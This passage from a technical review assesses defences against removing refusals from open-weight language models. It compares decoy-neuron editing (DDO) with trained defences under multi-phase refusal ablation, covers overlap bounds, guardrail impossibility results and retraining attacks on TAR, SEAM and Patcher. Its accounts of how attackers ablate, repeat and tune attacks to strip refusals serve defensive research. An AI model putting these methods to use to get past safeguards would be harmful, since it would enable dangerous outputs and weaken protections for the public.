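The 32% figure for Circuit Breakers at phase 0 is odd, because it means the judge counted almost a third of plain harmful requests as answered without any attack. The average over three judges in the main comparison was 11.3%. One possible cause is that Llama Guard 2 counts the incoherent text mentioned in the previous section as harmful. If so, the 75% at phase 3 may also be too high, and there is no way to check with only one judge.

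### What the attacker loses in quality

The conversation scores show what the attacker gives up to reach each worst case.

| Defence | Best phase for the attacker | ASR | Score before attack | Score at that phase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% | 7.89 | 7.47 | 0.42 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 75% | 7.73 | 7.11 | 0.62 |
| RepBend | 7 | 58% | 7.69 | 6.62 | 1.07 |
| DDO, rank 8 | 5 | 65% | 7.67 | 6.17 | 1.50 |
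| ReFAT | 7 | 60% | 7.37 | 3.46 | 3.91 |
| DDO, rank 8, tuned | 8 | 75% | 7.60 | 2.95 | 4.65 |

Against Circuit Breakers, the attacker needs two more phases than against an undefended model and loses about 0.2 points more. DDO hinders the attacker more. An attacker who wants the 65% success rate has to accept a model that scores 6.17, compared with 7.47 for the undefended model after its one phase. Muhamed and colleagues report a loss of about 1.9 points, but that is the loss by phase 8, when the success rate has already dropped to 53%. An attacker who stops at the best phase loses 1.5 points.

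ReFAT differs because its quality collapsed immediately. Its score fell from 7.37 to 2.46 at phase 1 and never rose above 4.40 afterwards, so the low success rates in phases 1 to 6 come from a model that had largely stopped giving good answers to anything. This still frustrates an attacker who wanted a working model, but the low rates are weak evidence that ReFAT kept the model's refusals intact. The 60% success rate at phase 7 is also hard to interpret, since a model with a score of 3.46 may be producing harmful text that is too poor to be useful.

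Small differences in these scores should not carry much weight. RepBend fell to 4.00 at phase 1, then rose to 8.29 at phase 2, higher than its score before the attack. The undefended model scored 3.91 at phase 6, between scores of 6.21 and 6.16. In RepBend's case, the second removal may have repaired damage from the first, but jumps this large also suggest that a score from a single phase is unreliable.

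Muhamed and colleagues describe the attacker's choice with a stopping rule. Let $U_t$ be the quality score after phase $t$, $c_t$ the cost so far, $\tau$ the lowest quality the attacker is happy with, and $\lambda$ the weight that the attacker puts on falling short of it. Going on for one more phase is worthwhile if

$$A_{t+1} - A_t > \lambda\bigl([\tau - U_{t+1}]_+ - [\tau - U_t]_+\bigr) + (c_{t+1} - c_t),$$

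where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The left side is the gain in success rate, and the right side is the extra loss of quality plus the extra cost. The aim of DDO, on this account, is to push the gains into later phases, where the loss of quality may outweigh them.

An attacker following the rule would look only one step ahead, so the rule poorly describes the attacker in the experiment. Against the first DDO version, the success rate falls from 6% to 0% at phase 1, so an attacker who followed the rule would never start, and the same would happen with Circuit Breakers. A sensible attacker would run all eight phases and then go back to the best one, because the whole attack takes only 15 to 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

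### Whether the cheap defence is comparable to the trained ones

In an abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Muhamed and colleagues wrote that DDO "matches" trained defences under the multi-phase attack. In the September version of the paper, they changed this to "comparable". Both versions give the same attack success rates, 65% for DDO and 58% for RepBend, the best of the trained defences. All the rates are whole percentages, which suggests the test used JailbreakBench's 100 requests. If so, the gap is seven requests, and "comparable" is fair. DDO's rate also falls within the range for the three trained defences tested, 58% to 75%.

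The claim is less impressive than it sounds because the defences are comparable mainly in that all of them failed on most requests. The phase results also leave out LAT and the two defences with contrastive losses, which are three of the six trained defences in the main Llama-3 comparison.

The headline results also come from different models. The paper's abstract reports both the 65% and the 18% under the automated weight edit as results for "DDO", but the 65% comes from a version with eight varied readings. The 18%, like the 1.8% for single-pass ablation, comes from the rank-1 version, which has one decoy neuron per edited layer.

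| DDO version | Single-pass ablation | Automated weight edit | Worst of eight phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1.8% | 18.0% | not reported |
| Rank 8 | 0.1% | 22.7% | 65% |
| Rank 8, tuned | 0.6% | 19.3% | 75% |

(The first two columns average three judges and the last uses one. The weight edit also noticeably changed the output of both rank-8 models on harmless prompts, so some of their answers may be degraded.)

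The mismatch matters little for the weight edit, where the rank-8 versions are only slightly worse. It matters more for the multi-phase attack, because a developer who applied the rank-1 version would not know how well it resists that attack. The rank-8 version also loses slightly more general knowledge. It scored 64.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects, compared with 66.8% for rank 1 and 68.1% for the undefended model. RepBend scored about the same as rank 8, at 64.4%.

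Muhamed and colleagues highlight the better of their two rank-8 results. With the other one, the comparison would be 75% against 58%, and DDO would tie with Circuit Breakers at the bottom of the table. But the 75% comes from a model whose conversation score had fallen to 2.95. One phase earlier, the tuned version was at 66% with a score of 5.27, and its highest rate through phase 6 was only 52%. An attacker who insisted on good quality might find the tuned version harder to break than the other. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on how much quality the attacker will give up, which a single worst-case figure does not show.

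The comparison also favours DDO because the researchers built the rank-8 versions with the repeated attack in mind, while the trained defences are public checkpoints from before the attack was published. A developer who retrained RepBend against repeated ablation might do better than 58%. Muhamed and colleagues report that none of the competing defences they retrained with settings from Claude Opus 4.6 beat DDO under the adaptive attack, but the phase table doesn't include any retrained competing defences.

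RepBend performs better on both of the harder attacks, with attack success rates of 58% in the phased attack and 1.3% under the weight edit. ReFAT looks much worse when the weight edit is included, because its highest rate across the two attacks is then 85.3%. DDO, however, takes minutes to apply. If two defences fail at about the same point, a developer has good reason to pick the one that is quicker to apply, but the Llama-3 results do not show that DDO is as good as the best trained defence.

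### An attacker who picks the best of several attacks

A larger benchmark gives some idea of whether these results are specific to one experiment. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the model's weights, and the fifth writes the opening words of the model's answer. Their attacker does not work in phases, but they report both the average harm over the five attacks and the harm from the most effective attack against each defence.

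One of the seven defences, INSEP, is the paper's own. It finetunes the model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, which leaves the attacker little difference to measure. Additional training terms keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A classifier rates how far the model complied, giving a harm score from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

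| Defence | Kind | Average harm | Harm under the best attack | Share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.85 | 99.0% |
| INSEP | trained | 0.08 | 0.17 | 100.0% |
| LAT | trained | 0.35 | 0.86 | 86.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | trained | 0.52 | 0.91 | 99.0% |
| ReFAT | trained | 0.70 | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| AMRA | weight edit | 0.06 | 0.12 | 53.8% |

LAT seems to help on average, but against the best attack it does no better than the undefended model. ReFAT and Circuit Breakers do not help under either measure. This pattern resembles the phase experiment, where a defence that stops one attack fails against an attacker who has a second option.

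AMRA, like DDO, edits the model's weights and takes little compute. As described in Truong's *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, it replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes, then corrects the parts of the model that read them. In Truong's own tests, the edit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by less than 0.5%, but Gemma-2-9B lost more usefulness. On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA has the lowest harm in the table, but nearly half of the model's answers were incoherent. Brugere and colleagues multiply safety, answer quality and retained knowledge into one overall score, on which AMRA (0.42) falls below the undefended model (0.47).

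These results come from the designers of the winning defence, who ran the rival methods at their published default settings. When Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of each of five methods on Qwen2.5-7B, the overall score for Circuit Breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76. That was still below INSEP's score, but it shows that a poor result at default settings is weak evidence against a method. They did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction against the defended model, and the prompts their attackers used came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training data. INSEP's low harm under the best attack is encouraging, but nobody has shown that harm would stay low over eight phases.

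DDO came out after testing for this benchmark had finished, so Brugere and colleagues describe it but did not run it. No independent comparison of DDO with trained defences exists yet. The benchmark suggests that the contrast between lightweight and trained defences is less useful than it looks, since three of the trained ones gave no protection against the best attack.

### What the threat model leaves out

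Muhamed and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the weights, can run the model freely and knows that the developer applied DDO. The first of two limits they place on the attacker is that it does no gradient training. An attacker willing to retrain the model has other ways to remove refusals, which the phase results do not cover.

The second is that the attacker cannot get the model as it was before the defence. In fact, anyone can download the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reach 73% in one phase, with a loss of 0.4 points of quality. The phase results are therefore best read as a simulation of a developer defending a new model before releasing it. They would also apply to an altered copy that a hosting platform defends before publishing it, as long as the person who made the copy does not post the undefended version elsewhere.

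The attack is adaptive only in a general sense, because it applies the same procedure to every defence and does not exploit how any particular one works. Tramèr and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, such attacks often miss weaknesses that a purpose-built attack would find. A generic attack that already succeeds 65% of the time leaves less room for a stronger attack to improve on it, but the true worst-case success rate could still be higher, and the ranking of the defences could change.

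The only attacks the researchers designed for DDO tried to find the decoy neurons and switch them off, as described in the previous section. The attacker followed each attempt with a single pass of ablation, and the study doesn't report what happens when the attacker switches off the suspected decoys and then runs the phases. These attacks also targeted rank-1 models, while the phase table covers rank-8 models.

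Muhamed and colleagues argue that the decoy neurons are hard to find because, in most of the edited layers they examined, a few ordinary neurons look much the same to the attacker. But in one late layer of the Yi model, the decoy neuron stood out about five times as strongly as the next candidate. They reply that an attacker does not know which layers the defender edited and would have to search the whole model. This fits poorly with their own assumption, borrowed from Kerckhoffs, that the attacker knows the defence. A defender could not change the secret choice of layers once a model is public, and an automated search over a few dozen layers is not much of an obstacle.

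The phase results also cover only Llama-3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, although the researchers tested DDO against single-pass ablation on 13 models. Other models may not behave the same way. Single-pass ablation of Circuit Breakers succeeded 1.1% of the time on Llama-3 and 77.6% on Qwen3-8B, so a defence's result on one model is a poor guide to its result on another. Larger models may also store refusal differently.

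### The case for raising the attacker's cost

Muhamed and colleagues call DDO a hardening layer that makes attacks more difficult, and accept that a determined attacker with enough resources will get past it. They argue that most people who want an unrestricted model are less determined, and either run a public tool that requires no expertise or download a copy that somebody else has already altered. A defence that breaks the standard tools would stop many of them, even if an expert could defeat it.

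They also think hosting platforms could use DDO to apply a two-minute edit to each altered copy of a model before publishing it. They think this would help most where a compliant model on someone's own computer makes serious harm easier, as with biological weapons or the sexual abuse of children.

The multi-phase attack is also easy, which weakens this argument. The researchers report that it is fully automatic, requires no expertise in machine learning, and works with the same general-purpose prompts as the single-pass attack. Each phase takes about two minutes, so DDO lengthens the attack from a couple of minutes to about ten, or up to 20 if the attacker runs every phase to find the best. DDO would hinder someone who has only the standard tools, but this advantage would disappear once those tools included the extra phases.

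One person can put in the 20 minutes and share the result, but everyone who downloads that copy gets the damaged model. Attacking the first DDO version takes five phases to reach a 65% success rate and leaves the model with an MT-Bench score of 6.17, whereas a single phase on the undefended model reaches 73% and leaves a score of 7.47. It is hard to say how many people this would deter, because MT-Bench measures ordinary conversation and nobody in the study checked how much worse the harmful answers became.

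## What the mathematical bounds do and do not guarantee

Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO and proved a theorem about it that limits how closely the directions an attacker removes can line up with the directions that cause refusal. The theorem covers a single estimate from one fixed set of measurements, so it does not conflict with the 65% success rate that the attack reached when repeated in phases.

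### The overlap bound

To remove several directions at once, an attacker starts with a contrast matrix, in which each column is the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The attacker uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix into perpendicular directions, or modes, ranked by strength, and removes the $k$ strongest. If the matrix has only one column, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, this is ordinary refusal ablation.

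The theorem splits the contrast into the part that the decoys produce and everything else. Let $s_k$ be the strength of the $k$-th strongest decoy mode, $p$ the size of everything else, and $r$ the part of that remainder that belongs to refusal. If $s_k > p$, then

$$\text{overlap} \;\le\; \frac{r}{s_k - p}.$$

The overlap is 0 if the removed directions are all at right angles to the true refusal directions, and 1 if the two sets share a direction. In the proof, the remainder can weaken the $k$-th mode by at most $p$, so every direction the attacker selects has a strength of at least $s_k - p$. The contrast contains at most $r$ of refusal, because the decoys are at right angles to refusal and add nothing to it. Dividing $r$ by $s_k - p$ gives the bound.

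For example, a refusal shift of 1 and a decoy shift of 10 give $p = r = 1$ and a bound of 1/9, or about 11%. The exact overlap is about 10%.

Muhamed and colleagues measured the decoy modes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not report $p$ or $r$. The table uses assumed values of $p = 2$ and $r = 1$ to show how the bound behaves. A "reader" is the direction along which a decoy neuron measures the incoming activations.

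| Decoys | Directions removed, $k$ | Strength $s_k$ | Overlap at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, single reader | 1 | 158.8 | 0.6% |
| One neuron, single reader | 2 | 0.17 | no guarantee |
| Four neurons, varied readers | 1 | 82.6 | 1.2% |
| Four neurons, varied readers | 2 | 5.59 | 28% |
| Four neurons, varied readers | 3 | 1.55 | no guarantee |

The bound is informative only if $s_k > p + r$, so meeting the condition $s_k > p$ is not always enough. For example, when four neurons share one reader, the second mode has a strength of 2.33, which is above $p = 2$. But the bound is then about 300%, and the overlap can never exceed 100%.

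The effective decoy rank is the number of modes stronger than $p + r/\varepsilon$, the threshold above which the overlap stays below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 10%, the threshold in this example is 12, and both designs have an effective rank of 1. With a tolerance of 30%, the threshold falls to 5.3 and the varied readers have a rank of 2, but their second mode would guarantee nothing if $p$ were 5 instead of 2.

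### Why more decoys are weaker decoys

Varied readers protect against more directions, but they make each decoy weaker. Suppose that the defender has a fixed total energy $B$, where $B^2$ is the sum of the squared strengths of all the modes. The first $k$ modes are each at least as strong as the $k$-th, so $k s_k^2 \le B^2$, and therefore

$$s_k \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The defender reaches this limit by dividing the energy equally among $k$ modes and giving the rest none. The number of modes should match the number of directions the defender expects the attacker to remove.

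In the decoys that Muhamed and colleagues built, the energy is far from equally divided. The four modes they list for the varied readers have a total energy of about 82.8, and more than 99% of its square is in the first mode. An equal split would give each mode a strength of about 41, which under the same assumed $p$ and $r$ would keep the overlap below 2.6% for up to four directions. The researchers note that varied readers cut the ratio of the first mode to the second from 934 to 15. This shows that the readers spread the signal, but the total energy also fell by about half, so the comparison does not isolate the trade-off.

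### Comparison with the measured success rates

Muhamed and colleagues ran two experiments in which the attacker removed several directions at once. Their main text gives a success rate of 39% for sixteen directions, which comes from the first experiment below. A table in their appendix gives 5% for what looks like the same defence, but that figure comes from the second experiment. All figures are attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

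| Directions removed | First experiment: single reader | Second: 1 neuron | Second: 2 neurons | Second: 4 neurons | Second: 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 21% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 29% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 16 | 39% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 32 | 79% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The models differ at least in their readers. The single reader in the first experiment points along the estimated refusal direction, while in the second the researchers randomly shifted every neuron's reader, even when there was only one neuron. They do not say whether this explains the eightfold difference, and they give no quality scores for either experiment. Until someone explains the gap, 39% is the safer figure for judging how well a single reader holds up.

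The first experiment fits the theory reasonably well. One strong mode protects against the removal of one direction, and protection declines steadily after that.

The second is harder to reconcile with the theorem, although Muhamed and colleagues say that it confirms the trade-off. The success rate for removing one direction rises from 10% to 27% as the neurons increase from one to four, but falls to 14% with eight. The claimed gain against sixteen directions, from 5% to 2%, amounts to only three requests if the test used 100. And in every column the attack nearly stops working when the attacker removes a second direction, which is where the guarantee weakens or disappears. This does not contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can be loose. The extra removals may also have damaged the model so badly that it could no longer give harmful answers. Quality scores would have shown whether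 this happened.

### From small overlap to a low success rate

The theorem is about angles, and a developer wants to know about behaviour. To connect the two, Muhamed and colleagues add an assumption that the attack raises the expected rate of harmful answers by at most $L$ times the overlap. Under that assumption, an attack with an overlap of at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\text{ASR under attack} \le \text{ASR without attack} + L\varepsilon .$$

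They describe $L$ as a modelling assumption and do not estimate it. In the earlier fixed-proportion decoy example, removing a direction that overlaps refusal by only 10% removes refusal entirely, so $L$ would have to be at least 10 to allow the success rate to rise from 0% to 100%. With $L = 10$, the 0.6% bound for the single reader permits a rise of about 6 percentage points, and the 28% bound for the second varied mode permits any success rate.

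The theorem also assumes that the decoys are at right angles to every direction that causes refusal. DDO enforces this for only one estimated direction per layer. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, so a decoy could point partly along a refusal direction that the defender never measured. An attacker who removed such a decoy would weaken refusal too.

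Even then, perpendicular directions may not be enough, because the theorem covers only a single layer. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference of averages, and found that removing either direction reduced the other's presence in later layers. Later layers transform the activations nonlinearly, so a change that doesn't affect refusal at the layer where the attacker makes it can still affect refusal in later layers.

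### Why the bound does not cover repeated attacks

When an attacker removes a direction and measures again, the contrast matrix changes. The strongest decoy may be gone, the decoy neurons may receive different inputs, and refusal may make up a larger share of what remains. The old values of $s_k$, $p$ and $r$ no longer apply. An effective decoy rank of 8 would limit the overlap for an attacker who removes up to eight directions from one measurement, but it would not guarantee resistance to eight phases of measurement and removal.

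Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this and call the effective rank a diagnostic for interpreting the phases. Reapplying the theorem after each phase would require measuring all three quantities again on the altered model. Their paper reports the decoy modes only for unattacked models.

### The game between attacker and defender

For repeated attacks, Muhamed and colleagues offer a game in place of a guarantee. The defender moves first by releasing an edited model. The attacker studies it and chooses the attack $a$ with the highest payoff,

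$$A(a) - \lambda\,[\tau - U(a)]_+ - c(a),$$

where $A$ is the success rate, $U$ the quality of the attacked model and $c$ the cost of the attack. As in the phase experiment, $\tau$ is the quality the attacker wants and $\lambda$ is the weight on falling short of it. The defender looks for the edit that leaves the attacker's best choice least successful, counting the cost of the edit and any harm to the model's normal quality.

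The stopping rule described earlier comes from subtracting the payoff at one phase from the payoff at the next. The attacker continues only while the added success outweighs the added loss of quality and the added computation together. For the first rank-8 version of DDO and an attacker who wants a conversation score of 7, the success rate rises by 36 percentage points between phases 4 and 5, and the shortfall in quality grows by 0.81. Leaving aside the two minutes of computation, the fifth phase is worthwhile unless the attacker values one point of quality at more than about 44 percentage points of success.

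The phase results showed that an attacker who looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Looking only one step ahead is reliable only if the payoff rises to a single peak and then declines, but the measured success rates often fall and then rise again.

### General limits on guardrails

Some researchers have tried to prove that no guardrail of a given kind can resist every attacker. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The bad part has a weight $\alpha$, which may be tiny. Each sentence of bad text in a prompt is evidence for the bad part, and the model shifts its weight accordingly. If each sentence supplies at least $b$ units of evidence on average, some prompt of

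$$N = \frac{1}{b}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\eta} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average behaviour score within $\eta$ of the bad part's level.

This result is worrying for safety training because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad part becomes rarer. With a weight of about two in a billion, $b = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the formula gives 2.6 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence. These values are in the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, and in their experiment with Llama 2 13B the behaviour changed after about three sentences. Generating many answers and keeping the best also adds only a logarithmic term to the required length, while a protective prompt raises it roughly in proportion to the protective prompt's own length.

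The proof depends on the bad part of the model staying bad after any prompt. A model that always recovers from harmful text cannot have such a part, and the theorem does not settle whether training could produce a model like this. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts of a real model, so they used finetuned models as stand-ins. They tested attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, rather than dangerous instructions. They acknowledge that the result does not cover behaviour that training has removed completely, and that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail.

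Other proofs use classical results about computation. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no guardrail is robust against adversarial prompts. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) draws on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do a particular thing. A filter therefore cannot correctly sort all code into harmful and harmless by what the code does.

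The impossibility result rules out a perfect filter, but it gives little information about how often a good one will fail. A filter can block all code that it cannot verify, but it will then refuse some harmless code too. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a perfect filter exists in principle even if nobody could build it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends that a policy state which errors it tolerates, at what rate and against which adversary. Such a statement is more useful to a developer than the impossibility result.

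*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence wrapped around a model cannot eliminate every failure if the defence is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. Continuous means that small changes in the defence's input cause only small changes in its output. A filter that switches abruptly from passing text to blocking it is not continuous, so this form of the result does not apply to it.

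For open-weight models, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the DDO theorem. It studies defences that slow down harmful retraining. Its own method greatly enlarges some of a layer's singular values, which determine how much the layer stretches its input, then adds another layer that cancels the effect so the model's answers stay the same. Small changes in the weights now change the error sharply, which forces the attacker to take smaller training steps. In the best case for the attacker, the number of steps grows with the square root of this sharpness, so a hundredfold increase means about ten times as many steps.

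Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training, but this requires a linear increase in the model's size. The limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including their own, and they conclude that a lasting defence would have to work in some other way.

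## Experiments in which the attacker may retrain the model

To ablate refusal, an attacker must first locate it inside the model, and a decoy can mislead that search. An attacker who retrains the model can skip this step by collecting harmful requests paired with compliant answers and training on them. Gradient training then changes whichever weights make those answers more likely. Muhamed and colleagues did not test DDO against an attacker who retrains the model.

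A model trained to refuse usually still has the knowledge from its original training, so an attacker who retrains it only has to teach it to comply. If the developer kept the knowledge out of the model, the attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes far more data. Of the defences that researchers have tested against retraining, the one that withstood the longest retraining removed knowledge rather than relying on refusal.

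### Early claims that failed when others repeated the test

Tamirisa et al. (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which simulates retraining attacks while it trains the model. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $a(\theta)$ for the parameters after a simulated attack $a$. TAR minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(a(\theta))\bigr],$$

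where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ measures how harmful the attacked model is. Tamirisa et al. reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of training steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. In the 2024 preprint they concluded that no earlier method had withstood the tests they used.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence that pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's designers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original code never shuffled the training examples, so the same attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the original training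 settings, the most successful run made the defended Llama-2 7B almost as harmful as the undefended model.

TAR failed in a similar way. Its main version, which suppresses knowledge, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score to about 25% on WMDP-Bio, a four-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. Guessing would give the same score. Tamirisa et al. had reported that two of three retraining attacks did not raise the score and that the third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of every attack passed 60%, close to the original model's score.

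TAR seemed strong partly because it made the start of retraining unstable, so the attack damaged the model before recovering the knowledge. A routine change to the training schedule avoided the instability, and the attack then succeeded consistently. Athalye and colleagues had found a similar problem in defences for image classifiers.

The first public TAR model scored about 25% when evaluators took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. Without any retraining, it scored above 45% when they put the question in the model's usual chat format and read the whole answer. Tamirisa et al. later released a version that corrected this fault, but it often gave garbled answers to basic biology questions and solved only 4.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

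Qi and colleagues concluded that designers should claim less and state the limits of their claims. They compared such claims to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A defence that resists a stated kind of retraining for a stated number of steps could be useful in the same way, provided that the tests cover the attack methods within those limits.

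### Defences against retraining under simpler attacks

An attacker with the weights can also skip the retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, a study from May, tried refusal ablation on TAR and on SEAM, a defence that makes retraining backfire. SEAM adds this term to the training loss:

$$\cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}},\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}\bigr).$$

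Minimising the cosine makes the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a training step that improves the model's harmful answers worsens its ordinary ones.

Kuo and colleagues applied each defence to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a refusal version of TAR. They attacked the models with ablation, by starting the model's answer with a fixed compliant opening, and with both together. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on three public collections of harmful requests.

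| Requests | Defence | No attack | Opening words | Refusal ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
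| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against ablation. TAR did better, but it lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. TAR's resistance also varied between model families. Among models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, ablation succeeded on 16% of the BeaverTails requests when TAR was applied to Llama and on 76% when it was applied to Gemma.

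The ablation figures are per-prompt worst cases. The attacker tried 96 settings of the attack on each request, and the request counted as answered if any setting worked. The rates in the phase experiment with DDO each describe a single altered model, so they are not comparable with the ablation figures. Kuo and colleagues also measured what an attacker would achieve with fewer attempts, with settings chosen either at random or by their success on a separate validation set.

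| Requests | Defence | 1 random | 20 random | 1 selected | 5 selected | 10 selected | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4 | 39 | 58 | 69 | 70 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 19 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4 | 49 | 84 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 13 | 52 | 30 | 47 | 52 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5 | 56 | 8 | 90 | 93 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 30 | 66 | 40 | 56 | 61 | 77 |

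A random setting hardly ever works against SEAM, but an attacker who selects one in advance reaches 58% success on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench. On HarmBench, one selected setting reaches only 8% and five reach 90%, so an evaluator who allowed one attempt would have underestimated the attack. Selection helps less against TAR, where different settings seem to succeed on different requests. To get the full rate, an attacker would have to run many altered copies of the model and pick out the useful answers.

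The two tables give different success rates for ablation against TAR on HarmBench, 33% in the first and 77% in the second, for what appears to be the same search. The higher figure is more plausible, because 20 random settings already reached 66%. That leaves BeaverTails as the only collection on which TAR clearly held. However, ablation succeeded 83% of the time in a later experiment in the same study, which used a different judge and a separate set of BeaverTails requests.

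That later experiment also included real retraining. The attacker retrained the model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and reached a success rate of 76.6% on the undefended model. Five defences against retraining lowered the rate to between 50.4% (TAR) and 75.8%. Kuo and colleagues then added their own method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates refusal ablation during training, much as ReFAT does.

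| Defence | Retraining (ASR) | Refusal ablation (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART, which trains against ablation, gave no protection against retraining, while TAR, which trains against retraining, helped only modestly against ablation. A developer who wants protection from both has to train against both, and a model trained that way still failed on two-thirds of requests under ablation. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who host a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources than retraining takes.

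### Training against longer simulated attacks

TAR computes a new simulated attack for every update of the model, so long simulations soon become too expensive. A study from June, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), presents Patcher, which reuses each simulated attack many times. It starts from the usual objective of adversarial training, applied to the model's weights:

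$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta, x, y)\bigr].$$

The inner maximum is the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker could make within the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, and the outer minimum is the defender's best response. Earlier methods kept $\delta$ small, but retraining can move the weights a long way. Patcher therefore runs a malicious retraining attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights as $\delta$. It then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

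$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta).$$

The main experiments weight the two terms equally. They run for 15 rounds of 1,000 steps and compute a new $\delta$ for each round.

Patcher's designers justify the longer simulations with a bound on $\sigma$, the relative error in the gradient that the defender uses for training. For a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and a simulated one of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps,

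$$\sigma \le \eta\bigl(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\bigr) + O(\eta^2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of a training step, $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound how quickly the attacker's and the defender's gradients change, and $G$ bounds the ratio of their sizes. A longer simulation reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Reusing an attack adds only a term of order $\eta^2$, which is small if the defender does not reuse it for too long. The bound assumes the simulated attacker has the same data as the real one, and it applies to the error in the gradient, not the attack success rate.

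In the main test, the attacker retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. The success rate was 20.9% against Patcher and 51.1% against ordinary safety finetuning. The researchers then varied the attack, the model and the judge. Success rates here and below are averages over three collections of requests.

| Condition | Ordinary safety finetuning | Patcher |
|---|---|---|
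| Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful examples from a second source | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| Harmful examples from a third source | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Most damaging change to the training settings | 79.9% | 64.4% |
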